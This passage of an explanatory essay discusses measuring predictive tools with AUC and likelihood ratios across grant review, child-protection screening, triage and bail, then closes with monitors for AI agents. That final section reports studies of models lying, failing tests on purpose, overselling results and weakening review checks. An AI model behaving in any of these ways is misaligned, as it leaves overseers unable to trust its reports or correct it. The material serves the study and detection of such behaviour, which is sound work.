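According to the newsletter, the disagreement is partly due to method. Fang and colleagues modelled the number of citations directly, while Li and Agha used its logarithm, which suits a measure dominated by a few very large values. That choice affects the slope and the 1% figure but not the AUC, because taking logarithms doesn't change which grants are above the median.

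Restricting the data to well-scored grants lowers the AUC because it removes the easiest comparisons, those between a strong application and a poor one, so the reviewers are judged on near-ties. Similarly, the office's tool has an AUC of 0.75 across all 10,000 cases but 0.64 among the 2,000 it ranks highest, although its scores are the same. If NIH scores and later productivity followed a joint normal distribution, an AUC of 0.54 in the top fifth would correspond to about 0.58 across all applications. By that estimate, the restriction hides some of the reviewers' skill, but not much. Reviewers may be better at recognising seriously flawed proposals than the model implies, and most observers, including Fang and colleagues, believe they can recognise them.

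For a manager, the more relevant comparison is between the proposals that reviewers chose and those they would have turned down. The NIH had a rare chance to make it in 2009, when a government stimulus paid for projects that had missed the normal cut. According to New Things Under the Sun, Park, Lee and Kim found that 7% of normally funded projects produced a paper among the most cited 5%, compared with 4% of stimulus projects. The difference is real but modest, given that the normally funded projects include the reviewers' top choices.

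Journals offer another way to address the problem, because a rejected paper is usually published elsewhere and cited there. Card and DellaVigna followed about 30,000 submissions to four economics journals and found that, even among rejected papers, those with better reviews were later cited more. Siler, Lee and Bero found a similar but weak correlation at three medical journals, but those journals had rejected the 14 submissions that later became the most cited.

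Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, tried to correct for the missing outcomes statistically. They had reviewers' individual scores for 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish funder of mostly medical research, which funded about 17% of them. Their method models which proposals get funded, then uses that model to adjust the estimated link between scores and results. This requires a variable that affects funding but not research quality, and they used the reviewer's workload that month, which ranged from 1 to 189 proposals. If busy months also brought weaker proposals, the correction would be wrong.

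After the correction, scores in general predicted later results weakly or not at all. Franzoni and colleagues also separated reviewers by how closely their own publications matched the proposal. Among the closest quarter, a score one fifth of the scale worse was associated with 63% fewer citations, while the other reviewers' scores had no significant link to citations. These specialists were reliable when they disliked a proposal but made large errors when they praised one. A single AUC for a whole panel can therefore combine reviewers who predict well with reviewers who hardly predict at all.

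### A child protection hotline

Allegheny County's child maltreatment hotline is one of the few places where researchers have published both the decisions people made and the outcomes for each tier of a tool's risk scores. When someone reports a child, call screeners decide whether to "screen in" the report, or open an investigation. The tool estimates the chance that a court will remove the child from home within two years. *Developing Predictive Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2017) applied the tool to past reports, which screeners had handled without it.

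| Tier | Share of reports | Removed within two years | Screened in at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 1.8% | 24% |
| Medium | 28% | 4.4% | 36% |
| High | 27% | 8.9% | 49% |
| Highest | 24% | 22.3% | 75% |
| All | 100% | 9.7% | 47% |

The screeners opened investigations three times as often in the highest tier as in the lowest. But they screened out a quarter of the highest tier, where more than one child in five was later removed, and about one investigation in ten went to the lowest tier.

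Their decisions can be measured in the same way as those of the office's staff. The authorities later removed 13% of the children screened in and 5% of those screened out. With just under half of the reports screened in, these rates imply a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 and an AUC of about 0.62. The screened-in reports covered roughly 70% of the later removals. If the county had investigated the same number of reports from the top of the tool's ranking, it would have covered about 80%.

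That gain is much smaller than the office's, mainly because the county investigated nearly half of all reports, which leaves little room for any method of selection to do better. Both figures are also rough. Screening in a report starts the process that can end in removal, so some of the gap between 13% and 5% may result from the decision itself rather than from foresight. The tiers in the table include the reports used to build the tool, which makes its performance look better than it is.

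The 2017 AUCs had a similar flaw. The study reported 0.76 to 0.77 for the tool and 0.88 for a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees. Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018), in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*, found two mistakes. The 2017 researchers had split some siblings from the same report between the training and test data, and siblings tend to share an outcome. They had also chosen the tool's variables using all the data, including the test cases. After correcting both mistakes, Chouldechova and colleagues got an AUC of 0.74 for a copy of the tool and 0.77 for a random forest.

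Vaithianathan and colleagues also compared the tool with simple rules that flagged the same share of reports. One rule flags any report involving a person named in at least two other reports during the past year. It flagged 21% of reports, and 15% of those ended in removal. Of the 21% that the tool scored highest, 27% ended in removal. A manager could run the same comparison before buying any tool, since a one-line rule is often the cheapest alternative to both the software and staff judgment.

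### What people add to a tool's inputs

People who predict worse than a tool may still have information that it lacks. Screeners at the hotline hear the allegation, which the first version of the tool did not use. Chouldechova and colleagues found no clear relation between the tool's scores and the risk ratings that screeners entered before seeing the score. The ratings may have captured something different and useful, or they may have been mostly noise.

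*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test to separate these possibilities. Suppose two patients are identical on every input the tool uses, but a doctor admitted one to hospital and sent the other home. If the doctor's choice rested only on those inputs and on chance, swapping the two decisions should be as likely to reduce the number of errors as to increase it. The test pairs up as many matching cases as possible, swaps the decisions within each pair with 50% probability, and counts the errors. It repeats the swapping and counting many times, for instance 1,000. If the real decisions have fewer errors than almost all the shuffled versions, the doctors must have been using information from outside the tool's inputs.

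They applied it to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut. Doctors often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for measurements such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. About 42% of the patients had an adverse outcome, defined as urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home.

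| Rule | Admitted | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 86% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 0 | 88% | 99% | 19% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% |

Alur and colleagues consider the score arguably more accurate than the doctors, since a cut-off of 1 catches almost as many adverse outcomes with fewer admissions. Yet the doctors passed the test. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions would have changed the number of errors in 44 pairs, and in 42 of those it would have added errors. The doctors' advantage may come partly from knowing which patients take blood thinners, which make bleeding more dangerous but don't count towards the score.

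The doctors' decisions also show why a likelihood ratio should be reported with the share of cases selected. Their ratio was 99 ÷ 76 = 1.3, hardly better than the office staff's 1.26. But they admitted 86% of patients, and 42% of patients had adverse outcomes, so their ratio could not have exceeded 1.32. They chose well whom to send home, as only about 3% of those patients had an adverse outcome. The office staff picked only 20% of cases, so their ratio could have been far higher.

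Alur and colleagues acknowledge that the test has limits. It needs closely matched cases, so it works poorly when a tool uses hundreds of inputs. It shows that doctors have information beyond this score's nine inputs, but a tool with more inputs might capture some of that information. The test also assumes that decisions do not change outcomes. In this hospital system, specialists rather than emergency doctors usually decided who needed urgent treatment, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

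Passing the test does not show that the extra information is worth collecting. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that consulting a person has value only if the answer could move a case across the threshold for action. Suppose the staff's picks carry the same likelihood ratio of 1.26 at every level of the tool's score. A pick in the office's top tier would then raise the estimated risk from 9.4% to 11.5%. If the threshold were 5%, the office would act on the whole tier anyway, so the picks would change no decisions. If it were 10%, the picks would move about 100 cases above the threshold, but acting on those cases would add fewer than two net true flags.

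Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They combined an X-ray model's predictions with five radiologists' readings of 500 chest images for five conditions, giving 25 combinations of reader and condition. The readings improved the model's predictions substantially. At a threshold of 50%, where many of the model's predictions fall, the readings had some value for decisions in all 25 combinations. At a threshold of 83%, they had none in 18 of the 25. Even among the cases where reader and model disagreed most, the reading had no value in 97% on average. These estimates come from fitted probabilities and treat the majority view of the other four radiologists as the truth.

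### Poor judgment or an unpredictable outcome

An AUC of 0.53 for past decisions might mean that the staff judged badly or that nobody could have done much better. The tool's AUC helps show which. If it reaches 0.75 with information the staff also had, the outcome was partly predictable and the staff left useful information unused. If the best available model reaches only 0.55, the low AUCs might be due to the records or to chance, and replacing the staff's judgment would gain little.

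The hotline data suggest how high a model's AUC can go. For the second version of the tool, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, tried four methods on 451 variables. Ordinary logistic regression reached an AUC of only 0.64. The other three, a regression that drops the less useful variables and two methods that combine many decision trees, all reached 0.76. Because these three work differently but reached the same AUC, the limit probably comes from the data. The limit is approximate, since one method had reached 0.80 in the 2018 comparison. It also applies only to the county's records, and a visit to the family might reveal more.

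For research grants, Fang and colleagues blame the "inherent unpredictability of scientific research". But specialists in Franzoni and colleagues' study had some success at predicting outcomes, which is evidence that the outcomes are not completely unpredictable.

Inconsistency between people can also make a group's combined decisions look less predictive than those of its individual members. Cheng and Chouldechova, in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that senior hotline workers were far more likely than junior ones to screen in reports with the same score. When screeners would treat the same report differently, some of the variation in decisions depends on who answered the phone, which cannot predict anything about the child.

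Sometimes past decision-makers were not trying to predict the outcome. New Things Under the Sun describes a study by Teplitskiy and Bakanic of 167 articles in the *American Sociological Review*, where reviewers' scores had no significant relation to later citations. None of the reviews the researchers read explicitly discussed future citations. Nearly all the comments gave general impressions, judged the soundness of the argument or made concrete criticisms. Computing an AUC against citations would evaluate those reviewers on a task they had not taken on. Similarly, the office's staff may have picked the cases where they thought they could help, which need not be the cases with the highest risk.

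If the staff did help, the records will make their judgment look worse than it was. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 picked cases were heading for an event and the staff's action prevented half of those events. The records would show the same 50 events among the picks, but the true likelihood ratio would have been about 2.1, and the AUC 0.60. Nobody could tell from the office's table whether the staff had chosen almost at random or had chosen fairly well and then prevented some of the events.

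## Past decisions as labels and as a filter on the data

The office could compare its staff with the tool because it knew how all 10,000 cases had turned out. Many organisations don't know all their outcomes. Some have only a record of past decisions, so they test a tool by how well it reproduces those decisions. Others learn the outcome only for cases that somebody acted on, or only for cases that somebody let through. Either way, the past decisions affect the AUC itself, and a weak decision-maker affects it differently from a good one.

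### When the decision stands in for the outcome

Suppose the office had no outcome data and tested its tool against the staff's picks. The 2,000 picked cases would be labelled positive and the other 8,000 negative. Let α be the share of labelled positives that are really non-events, here 1,950 of 2,000, or 0.975. Let β be the share of labelled negatives that are really events, here 150 of 8,000, or about 0.019.

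The measured AUC is the chance that a random labelled positive scores higher than a random labelled negative. If the tool's true AUC is A, the pairs divide up like this:

| Labelled positive | Labelled negative | Share of pairs | In the office | Chance that the positive scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Non-event | (1 − α)(1 − β) | 2.5% | A |
| Non-event | Event | αβ | 1.8% | 1 − A |
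| Both events or both non-events | | the rest | 95.7% | ½ |

Pairs in the bottom row leave the measured AUC at ½. The top row moves it away from ½ by (1 − α)(1 − β)(A − ½), and the middle row moves it back by αβ(A − ½). Because (1 − α)(1 − β) − αβ equals 1 − α − β,

measured AUC = ½ + (1 − α − β) × (A − ½)

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved this for labels mixed in any proportions. In the office, 1 − α − β is only 0.006, so the tool with a true AUC of 0.75 would score 0.502 against the staff's picks, and a perfect tool would score 0.503. With 10,000 cases, the sampling error is about 0.007, which is too large to distinguish either score from the 0.5 expected by chance.

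The multiplier, 1 − α − β, is the event rate among the picked cases (1 − α) minus the event rate among the others (β), here 2.5% minus 1.9%. When events are rare, this difference stays small even if the staff choose well. If they had caught 150 of the 200 events in their 2,000 picks, their own AUC for predicting events would have been 0.78, but a perfect tool would still have had an AUC of only 0.53 when scored against their decisions.

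Menon and colleagues conclude that as long as α + β is below 1, a higher true AUC always gives a higher measured AUC, so a developer can find the best of several tools without knowing α or β. They give evidence that hardly any other measure has this property. But comparing tools this way requires a great deal of data. In the office's test, the measured AUCs of two tools with true AUCs of 0.75 and 0.85 would differ by 0.0006, far less than the sampling error. Recovering the true AUC from the measured one means dividing by 0.006, which multiplies the sampling error by 160.

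The formula also assumes that, given the true outcome, the score carries no further information about the label. Events that the staff picked must have the same distribution of scores as events they passed over, and likewise for non-events. This assumption fails whenever the staff and the tool use the same information. At the extreme, a tool that copies the staff's decisions has an AUC of 1.0 against those decisions and 0.53 against the outcome. An office that selected tools by their AUC against past decisions would choose this copy over the tool with an AUC of 0.75 against the outcome.

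The assumption fails for the Allegheny County hotline. Later removals were eight percentage points more common among screened-in reports than among the rest, so the formula gives the county's tool an AUC of about 0.52 against the screeners' decisions. The screening rates published for each risk tier imply about 0.70. The difference probably arises because the screeners' decisions and the tool's scores both depended on the same things in a report, such as a family's history with the county, whether or not those things led to removal.

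### AI systems scored against committees

Funding agencies and conferences have records of many decisions but few measured outcomes, and three studies from 2026 score AI systems by how well they match people's decisions. The NIH's normally funded projects of 2009 produced a highly cited paper only three percentage points more often than projects that had missed the cut. By the formula, a system that predicted such papers perfectly would have an AUC of about 0.515 against the funding decisions if that gap is typical. A much higher AUC would have to come from something else that the system and the committee have in common.

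The remit of the funding call is one such thing. In *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding*, Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues (2026) studied 959 proposals to an Indian national programme. A screening committee had sent 323 to expert review and rejected 636. The researchers compared two methods: a large language model that judged whether each proposal fitted the programme's themes, and a search for words from a hand-made list of the programme's priorities. The AUCs in the last row are calculated from the paper's counts.

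| | Keyword list | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Kept, of 323 the committee selected | 255 (79%) | 148 (46%) |
| Kept, of 636 the committee rejected | 115 (18%) | 96 (15%) |
| AUC of the yes-or-no choice | 0.80 | 0.65 |

Nagarajappa and colleagues prefer the keyword list because a proposal dropped at this stage never reaches an expert, whereas reviewers can still reject a weak one that gets through. Their data show which method better reproduces the committee's view of what the call was for, a reasonable goal for a first screen, but not which method finds better research. If the committee was wrong to select a proposal, the method that dropped it was right, but the table counts this as a miss. No one knows how many of the 636 rejected proposals deserved expert review, either. The language model also worked under fixed rules that excluded proposals containing certain phrases, so its 46%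 describes one cautious set-up and is weak evidence about language models in general.

In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) had six language models score 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994. All six models were small enough for a funder to run on its own computers. The average rank correlation between a model's scores and the reviewers' was 0.22, and the highest was 0.33. Two expert panels had both scored 26 applications, and their scores had a correlation of 0.62 (95% interval 0.32 to 0.81). The models did about as well with only the title and summary as with the full proposal, and Sandström and Thelwall call the models' scores "pattern-based guesses".

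The models were at a disadvantage because they saw text without personal details, while the reviewers also rated the applicants' competence and may have known many of them. But closer agreement with the reviewers would not necessarily have been better, because a model could achieve it by reproducing bias against women. In a 1997 study of the same applications, Wennerås and Wold found that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get comparable scores. Sandström and Thelwall did not compare the models' or the reviewers' scores with what the applicants went on to achieve, although three decades of publications would now make that possible.

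The highest AUC comes from ICLR, a machine learning conference that publishes its rejected submissions and their reviews. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (Georgantas, 2026) tested AIPR, a commercial tool that scores manuscripts, on 300 submissions to the 2026 conference. Georgantas founded and runs AIPR, but fixed the analysis plan before matching any score to a decision, and the training data for AIPR's model ended before the conference announced its decisions. AIPR distinguished accepted from rejected papers with an AUC of 0.82 (95% interval 0.78 to 0.87). On a subset of 100 papers, AIPR reached 0.87 with a stronger model, while the same model with a one-paragraph prompt reached 0.80, a difference that chance could explain.

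The published percentages imply these counts:

| Score band | Papers | Rejected | Accepted as posters | Accepted as talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 59 | 53 | 4 | 2 |
| Second | 52 | 40 | 10 | 2 |
| Third | 56 | 25 | 22 | 9 |
| Fourth | 49 | 17 | 23 | 9 |
| Highest | 84 | 15 | 41 | 28 |

Reviewers had rejected 90% of the papers in the lowest band. Rejected papers made up half of the sample but 73% of submissions to the conference, and at the conference's rate about 96% of the lowest band would be rejections. The tool is much weaker at picking out talks among accepted papers. Computed from the five bands, its AUC is 0.84 for talks against rejected papers but only 0.58 for talks against posters. Georgantas claims only that the tool can flag weak submissions for a second look, and the counts support that.

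Human committees are also inconsistent. NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, had two committees review some of the same submissions, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. With that much disagreement at ICLR's acceptance rate, a second committee's decisions would predict the first's with an AUC of about 0.66. Accepting the same share of papers from the top of AIPR's ranking would give an AUC of roughly 0.71. By this rough comparison, the tool predicts a committee's decisions at least as well as another committee would.

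That doesn't make the tool a better judge of papers. Georgantas cites an estimate that AI wrote about 21% of the official ICLR reviews that year. Where a language model wrote the review, the tool and the label may share the same mistakes, which raises the measured AUC without making the tool more accurate. The 15 rejected papers in the highest band may be the tool's errors or the reviewers', and we can't tell which from the decisions. Later citations might help, since the rejected papers are public. Most organisations can't follow up on the cases they turned down in this way.

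### Outcomes known only for some cases

A court learns whether a defendant would reoffend before trial only if a judge releases them. A bank learns about defaults only from the loans it makes, and a hospital confirms a heart attack only in the patients it tests. In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) find the same problem in hiring, child protection and tax audits. Researchers call these outcomes selective labels because an earlier decision determines which of them are observed.

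Suppose the office discovers an event only by opening the case. It then has outcomes for the 2,000 cases the staff picked, including 50 events, and none for the other 8,000. The staff's weak judgment helps in evaluating the tool, because they picked events and non-events at nearly the same rate. The picked cases therefore resemble the whole caseload, with an event rate of 2.5% instead of 2%. If the picks were also unrelated to the score among events and among non-events, the tool's AUC in the picked cases would still be 0.75 on average. A filter that chooses well distorts the AUC more. If the office had opened the tool's own top 2,000 cases, the tool's AUC among them would have been only 0.64.

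Weak selection finds few events, which makes the AUC estimate less precise. With 50 events instead of 200, its standard error is 0.034 instead of 0.017. The office also can't tell from the picked cases alone that its staff chose weakly, because the likelihood ratio of a pick depends on the events they missed. The tool can score both picked and passed-over cases, so the office can check whether their scores are similar, but not whether the cases differ in ways nobody recorded, such as a worrying phone call that led staff to open a case.

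Counting every unopened case as a non-event does little harm when comparing tools. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) proves that, when only some events are labeled and everything else counts as a non-event, the tool with the higher expected AUC also has the higher true AUC. By the mixing formula, the office's tool would have an AUC of 0.746, almost its true value, because α would be zero and β only 1.5%. But the base rate would appear to be 0.5%, and the top 5% of cases would appear to contain 12 events instead of 47. At a threshold of 5%, the office would wrongly conclude that even these cases were not worth acting on.

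A more cautious version fills in labels only for cases that many experts would reject. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga et al., 2018) proposes this for situations where experts agree because of their expertise. If they agree because of a shared habit, the filled-in labels only repeat past decisions, with the distortions that the mixing formula describes.

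Statisticians often use weighting instead. They weight each case with a known outcome by one divided by its chance of being picked, so that a case of a kind the staff rarely opened represents the many similar cases they left closed. This works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that this holds when doctors predict whether patients will recover brain function. The doctors' predictions affect which recoveries anyone can observe, and may rest on bedside signs that no database contains.

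### Decision-makers who differ in leniency

Courts often assign defendants to judges more or less at random, and some judges release more people than others. A defendant whom one judge detained might have gone free under another, so the lenient judge's cases show outcomes that the strict judge's cases hide. Take two invented judges with 1,000 randomly assigned defendants each:

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
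|---|---|---|
| Released | 900 | 700 |
| Released and reoffended | 90 | 60 |

Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, used such differences to compare a tool with human judges, by a method they named contraction:

1. Take the defendants whom the most lenient judge released, since their outcomes are on record.
2. Remove those to whom the tool gives the highest risk until the number left equals the number the strict judge released. Here that means removing 200 of the 900.
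3. Count the reoffenders among the remaining 700 and compare them with the strict judge's 60.

If 45 reoffenders remain, the tool seems to do better than the strict judge at the same release rate. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) reports that such comparisons have shown algorithms outperforming some judges.

Contraction can't test a tool that would release more people than the lenient judge did. It also assumes that the tool would have detained all 100 people whom that judge detained. Suppose the tool would have released 30 of them in place of 30 people in the final group, and that four of the people replaced had reoffended. The known count would fall to 41, but any number of the 30 newly released people might have reoffended, so the true total would lie between 41 and 71, a range that includes the strict judge's 60. Rambachan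 and colleagues make the same criticism in general terms: the method gives only one point from a range of possible values. The range narrows as the most lenient judge releases more people.

Chen and colleagues treat the choice of judge as an instrument, something that changes the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. With two judges, they estimate the share of all defendants who would reoffend if released by dividing the difference in reoffenders by the difference in releases, here 30 ÷ 200 = 15%. The estimate is exact only if the people whose release depends on the judge are, on average, as risky as all defendants. In this example, that assumption would imply that 60 of the 100 people whom the lenient judge detained would have reoffended. Chen and colleagues consider it too strong for many real situations.

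Arnold, Dobbie and Hull take a different approach in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*. If a judge released nearly everyone, the reoffending rate among that judge's defendants would be close to the rate for all defendants. There may be no such judge, but researchers can extend the trend from the judges they have. Here, 8.6% of the defendants released by the strict judge reoffended, as did 10% of those released by the lenient one. A straight line through these two points reaches 10.7% when everyone is released, well below the 15% from the other formula.

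Each estimate depends on its assumption. Without those assumptions, we know only that between 0 and 100 of the lenient judge's 100 detained defendants would have reoffended, so the overall rate is between 9% and 19%. When there are more judges, Chen and colleagues take the highest of the lower limits and the lowest of the upper limits. They compared these limits with the exact formula on 10,459 home loans with known outcomes, simulating ten loan officers and hiding the outcomes of the loans they refused. Classifiers trained with the limits predicted better than those trained with the formula, even when the formula's assumption held, probably because dividing one uncertain estimate by another gives unstable results.

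These limits are of little use to the office because its staff opened only 20% of cases, so the base rate could be anything from 0.5% to 80.5%. Rambachan and colleagues narrow such ranges by restricting how much cases with unobserved outcomes may differ from the rest. The office might assume that, at any given score, the event rate among unopened cases is between half and twice the rate among opened ones. The event rate in its top tier would then lie between about 7% and 21%. At a threshold of 5%, acting on that tier is worthwhile anywhere in that range, but at 10% the office can't tell whether it is.

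Rambachan and colleagues applied this approach to personal loans at a large Australian bank. When they ignored unrecorded differences between funded and unfunded applicants, a credit score seemed more accurate for people with higher incomes than for those with lower incomes. They then calculated how large those differences would have to be to eliminate this accuracy gap, so that a reader who knows the bank's business can judge whether that size is plausible.

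The office could more simply open some of the passed-over cases at random. A court can't easily release defendants at random, but an extra investigation may cost little. In 400 randomly opened cases, the staff would expect to find seven or eight events, which would put the base rate between roughly 0.9% and 3.1%. The sample would also give the office its first measure of how many events its staff had been missing.

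## Monitors for rare misbehaviour by AI systems

Companies that run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as writing and testing code with little supervision, face the same problem as the office, but with rarer events. Agents occasionally cheat, misreport their work or switch off a safety check. A monitor scores each session (one run of an agent on a task) so that people can review the suspicious ones. Some of these monitors have an AUC close to 1 in tests, compared with 0.75 for the office's tool. But the tests often contain about as many sessions with misbehaviour as without, whereas in real use misbehaviour may occur in one session in fifty or one in many thousands.

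### A probe that detects deception

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that uses a language model's internal state instead of its words. The model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, with the weights chosen to separate two kinds of text.

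The researchers trained the probe on activations from layer 22 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Both examples in each training pair had the same true statement as the answer, such as that the blue whale is the largest animal. The user had told the model to pretend to be an honest person in one example and a dishonest person in the other, so the training text contained no lies. The probe scores a new answer by averaging the scores of all its tokens.

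They then tested the probe on answers the model itself had written in four kinds of scenario. Another model, GPT-4o, graded most of the answers as honest, ambiguous or deceptive.

| Scenario | Honest | Ambiguous | Deceptive | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a character who has a reason to lie | 84 | 84 | 203 | 0.964 |
| Reporting a trade made on inside information | 669 | 324 | 336 | 0.999 |
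| Answering a manager who asks about that trade | 24 | 2 | 630 | 0.974 |
| Failing certain test questions on purpose, as instructed | 511 | 64 | 420 | 0.983 |

Deceptive answers outnumber honest ones overall, and in the third scenario they make up 96% of the total. The AUC compares only the honest and deceptive answers, leaving out the ambiguous ones, which are about one in seven and probably the hardest to classify.

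A monitor for everyday use needs a low false positive rate, so Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues ran a second test. They set the cut-off so that the probe flagged 1% of the model's answers to ordinary requests unrelated to deception. At that cut-off, it caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive answers, depending on the scenario.

The 1% false-positive rate holds only for ordinary requests, because honest answers in the test scenarios scored much higher, often above the cut-off. The researchers think the probe responds partly to whether a situation involves deception, whatever the model says. The result was also sensitive to the choice of layer. When they read the activations two layers later, the probe still separated honest from deceptive answers fairly well, but at the 1% cut-off it caught almost none of the deceptive answers in the two insider-trading scenarios. They call such probes promising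 but their current performance "insufficient as a robust defence against deception".

### False alarms at realistic frequencies

A monitor with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate has a likelihood ratio of 95, compared with 4.3 for the COMPAS label. By Bayes' rule, its PPV still depends on the base rate. Two of the base rates in the table come from Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which found severe overselling (seriously misleading claims of success) in 1.8% of a public collection of coding sessions and 0.1% of the research group's own sessions. The other two are hypothetical.

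| Base rate | Events per million sessions | True flags | False flags | PPV | Highest false positive rate for a PPV of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 18,000 | 17,100 | 9,820 | 64% | 1.7% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 0.95 | 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |

When 1.8% of sessions contain a real event, nearly two in three flags are correct. If only one session in 10,000 did, a reviewer would read about 106 flagged sessions for each real event.

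The table favours the probe because it assumes that every honest session looks like an ordinary request. Suppose that 2% of honest sessions touch on deception, for example because the agent has to explain a failure, and that the probe flags 30% of these. The overall false positive rate would rise from 1% to about 1.6%, and the PPV at a base rate of 1.8% would fall from 64% to 52%.

A PPV below 1% may still be good enough if a review takes few resources and a missed event is very harmful, as with the suicide prevention calls. Monitors differ in what happens after a flag. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Misalignment monitoring*, says that a flag means only that someone needs to review the agent's actions, and warns that the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate work. But the system can also stop a conversation, and developers have no general way to resume it, so a false flag may prevent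 a user from finishing the task.

### Sensitivity at a fixed low false positive rate

Most of the ROC curve is irrelevant to a monitor because the tolerable false positive rate is so low. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compared deceptive answers with ordinary ones and found an AUC above 0.998 in every scenario. Under the normal model from the worked example, an AUC of 0.998 puts the group means 4.07 standard deviations apart. The table shows how such a monitor would perform at increasingly strict cut-offs when one session in 10,000 is an event.

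| False positive rate | Sensitivity | False flags per million sessions | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 84% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 64% | 100 | 39% |
| 0.001% | 42% | 10 | 81% |

So this monitor could be useful at a false positive rate of 0.01%, where it would find 64 of 100 events and raise 100 false flags. But these figures depend on the normal model, and real scores may behave quite differently that far into the tail. A few odd but innocent sessions with extreme scores would be enough to invalidate the last two rows, so the error rates there have to be measured on real sessions.

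For this reason, some researchers propose reporting a misbehaviour detector's sensitivity at fixed low false positive rates (machine learning papers call this recall at a fixed FPR) and plotting its ROC curve on logarithmic scales, so that the strict cut-offs take up most of the plot. The idea comes from research on privacy attacks, where the rates used include 0.1% and 0.001%. An attack that identifies one person in 1,000 with certainty and guesses about everyone else has an AUC of 0.5005. An attack that does slightly better than chance on everyone can have the same AUC, but at a false positive rate of 0.001% the first attack finds about 100 times as many people as the second.

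Van Calster and colleagues' objection to the partial AUC also applies here, because no single false positive rate suits every base rate. Reporting sensitivity at several false positive rates, each a tenth of the last, mostly answers the objection, since readers can use the result that fits their own base rate.

Measuring very low rates takes many non-events. If the true false positive rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarm in n independent clean cases is

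(1 − f)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n × f)

This chance falls to 5% when n × f = 3.0, the natural logarithm of 20. A tester who sees no false alarm in n clean cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 300 clean cases without a false alarm, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes 30,000. The limit rises to 4.7 ÷ n with one false alarm and to 10.5 ÷ n with five. The 24 honest answers in the third scenario above could at best show that the false positive rate is below 12%.

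The rule assumes that the clean cases are independent and resemble the sessions the monitor will face. Thousands of sessions from one user, or variations on one prompt, provide much less evidence than the same number of independent sessions. Real traffic can also contain events that nobody has labelled. At a base rate of one in 10,000, 300,000 sessions would include about 30 events. The monitor in the last table would flag 13 of them at its strictest cut-off, and a tester who assumed that all the sessions were clean would count these as false alarms, on top of the three real ones. People therefore have to check the flagged sessions by hand, which is feasible because there are so few.

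Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, by contrast, took their clean cases from a collection of simple requests rather than records of real conversations, because the answers were unlikely to involve deception. These cases are almost certainly clean, but they are less like everyday use.

### How often coding agents misbehave

Transluce's study is valuable because it used sessions of real work, whereas most studies of misbehaviour use invented scenarios. The researchers took about 8,600 sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from their own use of coding agents. They looked for two behaviours. Overselling means telling the user that the work is more complete or better tested than the session record supports. Monitor evasion means weakening a review or check of the work without the user's permission.

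| | Public sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling, any | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion, any | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |

A case counted as severe if it was flagrant, such as an agent inventing test results, or if it had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live. The base rate varies more than 300-fold with the definition of the event and the people using the agent. A monitor with a likelihood ratio of 95 would have a PPV of 98% for any overselling in the public sessions, but 9% for severe overselling in Transluce's own sessions. One user accounted for 41 of the severe cases of monitor evasion, almost half, possibly because that user had written explicit review rules that the agents could break.

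There were too many transcripts (8,600) for people to read closely, so a language model, Claude Opus 5, judged them against a written rubric. Another model drafted the rubric from a description and some annotated transcripts, and the researchers rewrote it by hand where needed. They ran Claude Opus 5 with the rubric on 100 randomly chosen sessions, checked cases it had marked severe, and compared its verdicts with their own labels on a small set. After several rounds of changes, they gave every severe case to a third model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had to make the best argument that the agent had done nothing wrong and then decide whether the verdict should stand. They reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubric again.

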